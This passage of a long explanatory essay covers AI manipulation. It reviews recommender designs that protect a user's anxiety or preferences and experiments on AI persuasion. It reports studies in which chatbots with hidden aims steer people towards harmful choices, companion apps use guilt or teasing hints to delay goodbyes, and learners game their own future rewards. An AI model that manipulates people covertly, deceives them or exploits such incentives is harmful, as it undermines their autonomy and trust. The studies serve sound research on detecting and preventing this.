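Even accurate advice can carry another risk. Jenkins and colleagues warn that as people trust an agent more, they tell it more and rely on it more, which shifts power towards the agent, perhaps too gradually for them to notice. Researchers can track that shift, but they can't establish how much it matters if the advice remains excellent. Some people would happily let an assistant run their finances, while others would accept worse investments to understand their own finances.

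### Whether there has to be harm

The AI Act's bans have a harm threshold. Krook argues that manipulation in general becomes a legal wrong only when somebody proves harm that goes beyond a social wrong. Many kinds of manipulation and deception are legal, such as getting children to eat vegetables by promising them rewards.

Few philosophers, if any, think that manipulation is wrong only because it harms people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that showing that a nudge is good for people doesn't settle whether it was wrongfully manipulative. Supporters of a legal threshold can accept this. Sunstein thinks manipulation is so common, and often so harmless, that the burdens of regulating it in general would far outweigh the benefits. A legislator could consider the stop-smoking chatbot wrong and still not want inspectors to spend time on it.

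Part of the disagreement is about what "harm" means, which a clinical trial couldn't settle. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably because it treats influence that compromises a person's reasoning as generally harmful. By that standard, the chatbot harms smokers even though their lungs recover. The Commission weighs their discomfort against their health and doesn't count their compromised reasoning as a separate harm.

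Evidence matters more to people who care only about consequences, because the harm may come later. Smokers who found out about the hidden techniques might stop trusting their doctors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites several studies in which products optimised for engagement, including some companions, fostered psychological dependence. A six-week study of the chatbot or the companion could easily miss effects like these.

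### Whether a benefit excuses the means

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes that a system can aim at something good for the user and still manipulate them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Most people would probably forgive him, but according to the entry, he plausibly should have used an honest method if he had one. On that account, the manipulation still involves a wrong, though the benefit to Tonya outweighs it.

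Manipulation may still be wrong when it serves the person's interests. Massimo Renzo argues that someone who manipulates you for your own good makes your happiness their aim but doesn't treat you as free to decide whether and how to pursue your own ends. A strict supporter of the interest-based view would answer that Tonya is safe, as she wanted to be, and that nothing is left to regret.

Sunstein's scheme allows for both reactions. When the manipulator is benign and well informed, he considers even highly manipulative influence acceptable on grounds of welfare, but objectionable on grounds of autonomy and dignity. He considers even mild manipulation unacceptable when the manipulator is selfish or badly informed.

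A trial could narrow the dispute over the stop-smoking chatbot. Suppose 8 in 100 smokers quit without help, 14 quit with a chatbot that explains everything it does, and 20 quit with one that hides its techniques.

> gain from the open chatbot = 14 − 8 = 6 quitters in every 100
>
> extra gain from hiding the techniques = 20 − 14 = 6 quitters in every 100

If the open chatbot had also helped 20 in every hundred smokers to quit, nothing would have justified using the hidden one, even for someone who cared only about health. Renzo's objection would still stand, but nobody would need to answer it, because the honest method would work just as well. As it is, hiding the techniques helps six more people in every hundred to quit. Some people would accept the hidden chatbot for that gain, and others would refuse it however many more people it helped. A developer could avoid some of the conflict by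 asking smokers in advance whether they would accept techniques they won't notice, and giving the open version to those who refuse.

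## Building a protected variable into a recommender system

Suppose the company that runs Ruth's video feed has decided to make her anxiety a protected variable. Its engineers could withhold information about her anxiety from the system. They could train the system so that it gains nothing by making her anxious. Or they could penalise it whenever her anxiety changes. These are technical versions of the bans on reading a feature, working through it and changing it. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on simulated users.

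### Withholding the variable

Deleting a field labelled "anxiety" would probably do little, because a large platform may not have one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. The platform represents each user by an embedding, a long list of numbers inferred from their past behaviour on the app. To score a video, it combines the embedding with facts about the video and the context, such as the user's location and the time of day. If anxious people use the app differently, some combination of the numbers in the embedding may reveal who is anxious, even though no single number measures anxiety.

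Two fairly weak signals can be enough. Suppose 20 in every 100 users are anxious. Of these, 60% watch videos about layoffs after one in the morning, and 50% reopen the app within ten minutes of closing it. Among the other 80 users, the figures are 15% and 10%. If the two habits are unrelated within each group:

> anxious share of users with the first habit = 12 ÷ (12 + 12) = 50%
>
> anxious share of users with both habits = 6 ÷ (6 + 1.2) = 83%

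The engineers could check for such leaks by asking some users how anxious they are, then training a separate model to predict their answers from the embedding. If it predicts them well, the engineers could retrain the embedding until the model fails. But the feed would lose other information drawn from the same habits, such as that Ruth works late, and a better model might still infer her anxiety. The company would also have to collect data on users' anxiety to run this check.

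Even perfect withholding wouldn't stop the feed from making Ruth anxious. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated the problem using a learner that received no inputs. In each round it had to predict two numbers that both averaged zero, so the most accurate prediction for that round was zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number made the first one easier to predict in the next round. Ordinary training didn't produce learners that exploited this. The researchers then added population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the learners often began to predict less accurately in one round to make the next one easier, although they couldn't observe what they were changing.

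### Moving the system between users

A feed that makes Ruth anxious tonight may lose some watch time now but gain more tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which would assign Ruth to a different copy of the system each night so that the copy that made her anxious would not gain the extra watch time.

The researchers tested the idea on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. By cooperating, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. They set up the learners to consider only the current round, so the learners should never have cooperated. Population-based training taught many of them to cooperate anyway. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small groups with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

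The experiments also suggest that setting a system to ignore future rewards may not be a sufficient safeguard. A Q-learning system with no population-based training and no weight on later rewards still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so the benefits of earlier cooperation tended to arrive when it was cooperating again.

Context swapping didn't work in the more realistic test, a simulated news feed where users become more interested in any topic the feed shows them and come back more often if they like their recommendations. Population-based training made the feed more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and swapping didn't prevent this. Swapping only weakens the incentive because, as Farquhar and colleagues later explained, the copies of the simulated world drift apart and each learner eventually returns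 to a copy it has already influenced.

### Scoring a video as if it had not changed the user

In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives, which change the score instead. The engineers first separate the delicate state, here Ruth's anxiety, from everything else relevant to the feed, such as how often she opens the app. They then draw a causal diagram covering several evenings and use Everitt and colleagues' path test to look for routes to the reward that pass through her anxiety.

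> video tonight → anxiety tomorrow → opens the app tomorrow → watch time

The company can't break this path by leaving anxiety out of the reward, because the feed is rewarded for watch time and Ruth's anxiety affects watch time. The feed can also affect her anxiety indirectly. A video might keep her up late, and the lost sleep might make her anxious. Farquhar and colleagues therefore delete every arrow into her later anxiety from the feed's choice or from the rest of the state, so no path runs from the feed's choice through her later anxiety to the reward.

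The training calculation still needs a value for Ruth's anxiety, so it uses a natural baseline, an estimate of how her anxiety would have developed if the feed had taken a default action. Let *a* be the video under consideration, *d* the default action, Z(*a*) and Z(*d*) the course of Ruth's anxiety after each, and U the expected watch time.

> ordinary score of *a* = U(*a*, Z(*a*))
>
> path-specific score of *a* = U(*a*, Z(*d*))

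Say that video A earns 5 minutes of watch time now and 4 more later because it makes Ruth anxious. Video B earns 7 minutes now and leaves her anxiety alone. If her anxiety wouldn't have changed under the default action, the scores are:

> ordinary: A = 5 + 4 = 9, B = 7
>
> path-specific: A = 5, B = 7

The ordinary feed shows Ruth video A, and the path-specific feed shows her video B. Now add video C, which earns 8 minutes now and makes her as anxious as A does. Its ordinary score is 12 and its path-specific score is 8, so both feeds choose C. The path-specific feed gets no credit for making Ruth anxious, but it does so anyway because C is the most watchable video. Farquhar and colleagues state that a system with no incentive to influence a state may still influence it as a side effect.

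### Choosing the natural baseline

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the baseline. The most principled is a policy baseline, where the engineers choose a recommendation policy they trust and simulate how Ruth's anxiety would develop under it. If they can't simulate that, they can use a state baseline, a rule for how anxiety usually develops from its present level. The simplest is a fixed state, which assumes her anxiety stays as it is.

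The choice of baseline can affect what Ruth sees. Suppose she has a performance review on Thursday that will make her anxious whatever she watches. On Wednesday, the feed has to choose a series whose next episode will play on Thursday night. She will watch a relaxation series for 2 minutes that night if she is calm and 9 if she is anxious, but a comedy for 6 minutes either way. If the baseline is a fixed calm state, the feed picks the comedy. If the baseline takes the review into account, the feed picks the relaxation series.

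Whichever method the engineers use, the baseline must not depend on the feed's choice, even indirectly. If they updated Thursday's baseline with the anxiety that Wednesday's video caused, the feed would again have an incentive to cause anxiety.

### A blocked path and a simulated feed

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a small game where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is too slow and earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

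The ordinary agent pushed the person in and earned 10 points. The path-specific agent scored each action as if the person would stay where they were, so it took the long path and earned 1. The researchers also calculated the totals with an 11-point penalty for pushing, which is easy to write into a reward in this simple case. The ordinary agent's total would then be −1, while the other agent would still earn 1.

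In another version, the agent acted at random a tenth of the time and sometimes pushed the person in by accident. When that happened, the path-specific agent took the short path, which was now clear. Its average return was 1.43. The researchers count this flexibility as an advantage, but it is less reassuring in a feed. A path-specific feed has no incentive to make Ruth anxious, but if news of layoffs at her company does, nothing stops the feed from learning which videos hold anxious people longest and showing her those.

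The second experiment used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The researchers treated users' interests as the delicate state but left loyalty unprotected, because they saw nothing wrong with a feed winning loyalty through good service. They ran each version 100 times, with 2,000 steps per run.

All three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary training. The policy baseline, which used random recommendations as its default, did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and the method added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping slowed learning, which made it look good early on, but it later made the feed more accurate and increased drift.

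The path-specific feeds still changed users' interests, and so did a feed that recommended articles at random, because in this simulation seeing an article always makes people more interested in its topic. Interests shift faster when users keep seeing the same topic. A feed that accurately predicts what users like keeps showing them the same topic, so some of the drift came from that accuracy.

### Stability

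This is why Farquhar and colleagues also require the protected state to be stable. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

Ruth's anxiety may not be like that. If the videos that interest her most also tend to frighten her, any feed that is good at interesting her will frighten her too. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar example, in which removing the incentive doesn't help because the content that best fits a user's current world-view also happens to radicalise them.

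One bad outcome under ordinary use can show that a state is unstable, but it is hard to show that a state is stable. A company could find that a month of its feed left 50,000 users no more anxious than before and still know little about the effect of a year's use, or of a change in the videos people upload. Farquhar and colleagues accept that stability is a matter of degree that has to be tested empirically, and that earlier methods relied on it implicitly.

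### Why experiments can't measure the path-specific score

To measure video A's path-specific score on real people, the company would need to know how long Ruth would watch after seeing A if her anxiety developed as it would have without A. It can show A to some users and the default video to others, but neither group sees A while their anxiety develops as if they hadn't.

Farquhar and colleagues say that running more experiments can't solve the problem, except for effects within a single time step. Suppose A keeps Ruth up until two. The late night affects tomorrow's watch time directly, because she is too tired to go out, and indirectly, through her anxiety. The path-specific score counts only the direct effect. To measure it, we would need Ruth to go to bed late but be as anxious as she would have been if A hadn't kept her up. No experiment can put the same person in both conditions on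 the same night. The paper cites a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that identifies the diagrams where this happens.

A simulation can get round the problem. A programmer can simulate the same evening twice, once with A and once with the default, and copy the anxiety from the second run into the first. The accuracy of the result then depends on how closely the simulated Ruth matches the real one. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an inaccurate estimate still removes the incentive, since the training model contains no path from the feed's choice to the protected state. But the inaccuracy may lead the feed to make poor recommendations, and its engineers would have no experiment to measure how wrong the scores were.

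### Penalising change

A penalty could lower video C's score, because it applies to any rise in anxiety, whether or not that rise benefits the feed. Suppose A and C each raise Ruth's anxiety by 2 points on a ten-point scale, and the engineers subtract *p* minutes from a video's score for each point.

> C with the ordinary score and a penalty: 12 − 2*p*, below B's 7 if *p* is more than 2.5
>
> C with the path-specific score and a penalty: 8 − 2*p*, below B's 7 if *p* is more than 0.5

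Combining the methods allows a much smaller penalty, because it only has to outweigh the one extra minute of viewing that C gets by being more watchable. But someone still has to decide how to weigh a point of anxiety against minutes of viewing, and path-specific objectives were partly meant to avoid such decisions.

The penalty also needs a baseline. Suppose Ruth's anxiety was 4 at the start of June and 6 at the end, and her employer announced layoffs in between. Without the feed, her anxiety would have reached 7, because she would have spent her evenings worrying. With a feed of random videos, it would have reached 5.

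> compared with the start of June: 6 − 4 = 2 points worse
>
> compared with a random feed: 6 − 5 = 1 point worse
>
> compared with no feed: 6 − 7 = 1 point better

The feed can therefore be penalized or rewarded for the same month, depending on the comparison. The company can observe only the 4 and the 6, and only if Ruth reports them accurately.

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues built a penalty of this kind for preferences. They first trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, to predict how users' preferences would change under a recommender not yet deployed. Some well-known recommendation algorithms can't be used for such predictions because they assume that preferences stay fixed, as *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes.

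The researchers then trained a recommender on the sum of three scores. One was engagement judged by the user's current preferences. The others judged the same choices by the user's starting preferences, and by the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations. The test used simulated users who chose more predictably when they had certain tastes, which gave the recommender a reason to push them towards those tastes. When the researchers let both recommenders train directly on the simulated users, the results were:

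| How engagement was judged | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By starting preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender pushed users towards a narrow range of tastes, and they ended up choosing things their earlier selves would have got almost nothing from. The penalty largely prevented this but also reduced ordinary engagement by about 30%. The rise in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum.

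A real company would have to rely on a learned model of its users. When the researchers trained the recommenders on such a model, the penalty still worked, and the model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. Its estimate of the penalised recommender's total was close, at 15.15 against a true total of 15.52. But it overestimated the unpenalised recommender, which shifted users more, at 7.17 against a true total of 3.36. A company that relied on the model's absolute scores could therefore miss a serious problem.

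Random recommendations are also a doubtful substitute for having no feed. Carroll and colleagues would ideally have compared users with people who could see all the content and fully control how their preferences developed. Nobody can collect data on such people, so they used random recommendations instead. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow even random recommendations closely. If most of the platform's videos are alarming, a random selection will be alarming too.

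In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues point out that judging a system by the preferences someone would naturally have had can still reward it for influencing them. This problem would remain even with a perfect estimate of the natural baseline. The would-be poet Derek would have kept his ambition without any AI, so a system judged by that ambition would still be rewarded for making him a poet.

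### What researchers have tried since

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies path-specific objectives to two small games. In one, a player who is usually strong but sometimes weak can defend its position or retreat, and an opponent sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. An ordinary agent learned to defend even when weak, so that the opponent would think it was strong. The path-specific agent, which got no credit for influencing the opponent, learned to retreat when weak.

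In the other game, an agent knows a number and earns points mainly when another player guesses it correctly, though a lie occasionally earns more. Because the agent can earn points only by influencing the other player, the path-specific agent learned nothing, not even to tell the truth. A tutoring app would have the same problem if its developer protected students' beliefs, since the app's purpose is to change them.

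Sahbane and colleagues got better results with shielding, which rejects any new strategy that fails a check for deception. The shielded agent learned the best honest strategy in both games. But the check went through every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games, and the agent had to start from a safe strategy. A feed would also need a definition of the forbidden influence precise enough for a program to check.

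These tests used toy problems, and there still seems to be no published trial of path-specific training on a live platform. The nearest evidence comes from a simpler attempt to protect users' sleep. In spring 2022, the platform that Luo and colleagues studied recruited 28 celebrities to record short videos telling people to go to bed. For about a week, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user after one reminder.

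Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, against 2% of the second. Late-night use in the first group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

Their explanation is that the ranking system learned about its users' interests from the reminders. It had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted, and when they responded to the celebrities in the reminders, it showed them more. This explanation fits the findings that the effect persisted after the boost ended and that exposure to related content also increased. The campaign was meant to help people sleep, but it left the system's objective unchanged, so the system used their responses to raise engagement. This doesn't show that path-specific training would have failed, because nobody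 changed how the system valued late-night viewing, but it suggests that a company should protect sleep in the training objective and keep measuring after a campaign ends.

### Finding out what the user's state is

All of these methods except deleting a field need an estimate of the protected variable. Sleep is relatively easy to estimate, but a platform usually has to infer anxiety, preferences and biases from behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behaviour is a poor guide to second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. It cites an experiment on digital addiction in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own use and kept them to the final weeks, even without being paid to. A system that looked only at their clicks would have inferred that they wanted to keep watching.

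A mathematical result suggests that more data of the same kind may not help. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an observer who sees which options a user picks but not how well those choices turn out. They first considered a fixed bias that makes the user mistake some bad outcomes for good ones. Suppose half the videos in a series are worth Ruth's time, and she recognises all of them but also mistakes 40% of the rest for good.

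> videos that seem worthwhile to her = 50% + (40% × 50%) = 70%

An unbiased user for whom 70% of the videos really are worthwhile would make choices with exactly the same probabilities as the biased user. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer who sees only choices can't tell the two apart, however long they watch. In their simulations, several kinds of classifier did no better than chance, even after 800 choices.

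They had more success with confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results more when they expect good ones. The observer can intervene by making an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a biased one discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. The simulated groups became clearly distinguishable within 16 rounds when the observer also forced users to keep picking the option, and within 27 when users chose freely. It is still unknown whether observation alone could reveal this bias.

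A feed could hardly use this test on Ruth, because it would have to show her a long run of deliberately bad recommendations, and she might leave out of annoyance before it learned anything. The researchers say that nobody should fabricate outcomes in practice, and that safe tests would need consent, low stakes and real evidence. Their proof also assumes that the observer sees only choices, but a feed could ask Ruth the next morning which videos were worth her time. Her answers might be unreliable, but they would add evidence that her clicks don't contain.

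Auditors can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring the system instead of the user's mind. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) proposes measuring how far users can change their future recommendations by changing their own behaviour, and how much other people's behaviour affects what they see. If Ruth started skipping videos about layoffs, an auditor could check how soon they disappeared from her feed. This would test whether she can steer her feed, but not whether the feed makes her anxious.

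### Which features could fill the slot

A path-specific objective suits features that the system can change and would otherwise score higher by changing. Preferences are the best example, and researchers designed most of these methods with them in mind. Under a path-specific score, the feed could still suggest a choir to Ruth, but any new taste she developed there would not raise its score. A penalty would discourage the suggestion if it changed her more than the baseline allows. Neither method distinguishes legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

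Biases are poor candidates for protected variables, although they are central to the mistake view. Ruth's present bias keeps her watching at midnight, but the feed can profit from the bias without strengthening it. No arrow leads from the video to the bias, so holding the bias at its natural baseline changes nothing. The engineers could instead protect the mistakes that a bias produces, such as an exaggerated fear of losing her job. But on the mistake view, the right baseline would be the amount of fear her situation warrants. If Ruth has been too relaxed about her debts, a truthful chart that alarms her moves her away from her natural baseline and towards a fitting level of concern.

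The reasoning view presents a different difficulty because it rules out influences based on how they work. The engineers could protect Ruth's capacity to reason, for instance by giving the feed no credit for watch time it gains by exhausting her. But to stop the feed from bypassing that capacity, they would need a diagram that separated the reasons Ruth considered from everything else that influenced her. Nobody has a reliable way to measure the two separately for someone scrolling through videos.

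Debt, health and religion, which legislators have often tried to protect, mostly need to be withheld from the system. An advertiser rarely profits by changing someone's religion, but it can profit by knowing it. A path-specific objective wouldn't prevent that use of the data. Withholding the data would help, but the system could still infer it from proxies. The interest-based view doesn't identify a variable to protect, because it concerns the purpose of the whole system. Its supporters would have to write Ruth's interests into the reward, which is the task that path-specific objectives were meant to avoid.

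Emotional dependence, which China's rules treat as protected, is a more promising candidate. A feed can increase it, the company can profit from the increase, and it leaves traces that are easier to interpret than a click. If Ruth sets herself a midnight limit, the company can count how often she overrides it. That count would miss dependence in people who never set a limit, and a feed trained to reduce the count might learn to discourage people from setting limits.

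## Which features AI persuasion works through

A company that makes Ruth's anxiety or debts off-limits to her assistant assumes that the assistant would influence her through those features. If it could change her mind just as well by giving her facts, the restriction would achieve little. Since 2025, researchers have tested this assumption on tens of thousands of people, mostly by having them chat with an AI that argues for a particular view. Most of the experiments concern political opinions, so applying the results to mattresses and loneliness takes some guesswork.

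### Personal data and plain facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each person rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for one side, and rated it again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

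The researchers tested three ways of personalising the arguments. The simplest gave the model the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. The others also used nine facts about the person, such as age, gender and party, to train either the model that wrote the replies or a second model that picked the most promising one. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion, and no method added more than 1 point.

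The model's instructions mattered more. Models moved people by 8.34 points when told to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.60 points, or 27% more, when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Two techniques from human campaigning did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. One recasts an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and the other, deep canvassing, draws on people's own experiences.

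Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations could explain part of this association.

Argyle (2025) also found that neither tailoring messages to individuals nor letting people interact with the AI was much more persuasive than a single generic message. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, however, a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

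Personal data may matter more outside politics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites an experiment in which AI-written messages were significantly more persuasive when tailored to people's psychological profiles. The adviser in *Annie, Are You Okay?* also gained influence by using personal context.

### Why AI beat champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who argue competitively or professionally, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

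The researchers then invited 43 of the debaters back and let them study the AI that had beaten them. They also added a version of the AI that had to write at roughly the same length and speed as a debater.

| Persuader | Average reply | Average wait | Persuasion compared with unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 words | 110 seconds | 4.1 points less |
| AI at human pace | 55 words | 92 seconds | 4.2 points less |
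| Unlimited AI | 294 words | Under 1 second | – |

When limited to a human pace, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion. The limits changed length, speed and claims together, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims. But in a separate analysis, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words.

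In another experiment, an AI also outperformed professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or a canvasser. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p, and the AI, using facts about what donations achieve, raised it by 21.3p.

Long, fast replies may also leave people less chance to object. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people thought an AI's position was fixed and so saw little point in arguing with it. Ruth's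 readiness to argue is therefore another feature that AI persuasion can work through, although legislators haven't put it on their lists.

### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, an AI fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals rated 81% of the models' claims accurate. But telling the models to concentrate on facts made some of them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

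The false claims don't seem to have been especially persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make information up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

Participants in the 2026 experiments were bad at noticing the errors. Whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (the correlation was 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

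An honesty rule could help when the conclusion is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Models that were free to lie could substantially increase belief in the conspiracies as well as reduce it. Instructing them to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies. An honesty rule would help less with a product recommendation, because an assistant can recommend an overpriced mattress using only true statements.

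### Manipulative tactics and hidden aims

An assistant might also persuade people by frightening them or making them feel guilty. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes nine experiments by Google DeepMind researchers with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, an investment or a pair of health supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers instructed one version to use particular manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive people or invent facts. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion, for instance by giving up part of a bonus.

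In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the first version and 8.8% of replies from the second. But the two versions were often equally effective:

- **Policy:** both changed opinions more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them.
- **Investments:** both beat the cards, and the manipulative version did better only at strengthening views that people already leaned towards.
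- **Health:** the manipulative version reversed more people's preferences than either alternative, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing ones.

An auditor who counted tactics in transcripts would therefore learn little about how much the model had influenced people. Some tactics may backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting. Results also differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries.

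Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, also found that psychological tactics added little. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. One group had an assistant that tried to help. A second group's assistant secretly aimed to steer them towards a harmful option. The third group's assistant had the same hidden aim and was also given a set of established psychological tactics.

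In the emotional decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful assistant, 42.3% with the assistant that had only a hidden aim, and 41.5% with the one that also had the tactics. For purchases, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative assistant. The paper gives two different rates for the helpful assistant, 28.3% and 35.8%, but both are well below 60%. At least three quarters of participants in every group found their assistant helpful.

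People with lower self-esteem were more likely to give in and switch to harmful purchases. The links between switching and either unemployment or trust in AI were too weak to be reliable.

The experiment shows that an assistant can do harm without special tactics, but the harm may not have come from secrecy. The manipulative assistants hid their aims and also argued for bad options, and an assistant that openly argued for the same options might have been just as effective.

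### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps provide good evidence of influence that doesn't depend on facts. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user's departure, such as guilt, neediness or a hint that the user would miss something. The sixth app, Flourish, designed for wellbeing, never did this.

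The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. After the neutral reply, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After a hint that the companion had something left to tell them, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics also kept people longer than the neutral reply did.

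Questionnaires suggested that people stayed out of curiosity or anger, not guilt or enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. Users repeated that they wanted to leave in three quarters of them and answered politely in over 40%.

The law is unlikely to protect curiosity or good manners from AI influence, and few people would want an assistant that never made them curious. A rule that protected only lonely people would miss much of this effect, because the researchers didn't select participants for loneliness.

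In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and judged the app. Needy or forceful replies made them more inclined to stop using it and to warn others. Replies that hinted at something left unsaid, which had kept people longest, did neither, although people rated them as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that relied on complaints to find its worst tactics could easily miss this one.

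### Covert argument and open argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert influence in everyday use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did too but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

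Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The covert chatbot had to wait for economic policy to come up, and many people may rarely have mentioned it, whereas the open conversation was designed to persuade from the start. The result therefore doesn't show that secrecy weakens an argument, but it is consistent with the idea that the amount of argument matters most.

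Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that success in studies hasn't translated into persuasion in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, expects meaningful influence to be harder to achieve outside the laboratory. But Ruth's assistant has an easier task than a political chatbot, because she brings up her sleep and spending herself.

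### Warning people during the conversation

Secrecy matters if people would discount an argument once they knew its purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a test on 60 British policy issues where AI had already proved persuasive. Telling people that the chatbot's purpose was to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. A simple label had only a small effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that a little teaching about AI can also help protect people.

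Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed warning in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. For 238 of them, an interface interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then marked manipulative replies, and users could click to see which tactic the chatbot was using and what hidden incentive the tactic might serve.

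Without the interface, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale. With it, they moved 3.3 points.

> reduction = (15.3 − 3.3) ÷ 15.3 = 78%

By the disclosure test, most of this influence depended on users not seeing how it worked. The exact percentage is less certain than the 12-point difference because participants discussed statements they had initially rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again, whatever happens in between. No participants received a warning without an explanation, so it is also unclear how much the explanations added.

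The chatbot planned its tactics before writing each reply, and the interface used that plan, which an outside auditor would not have. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all.

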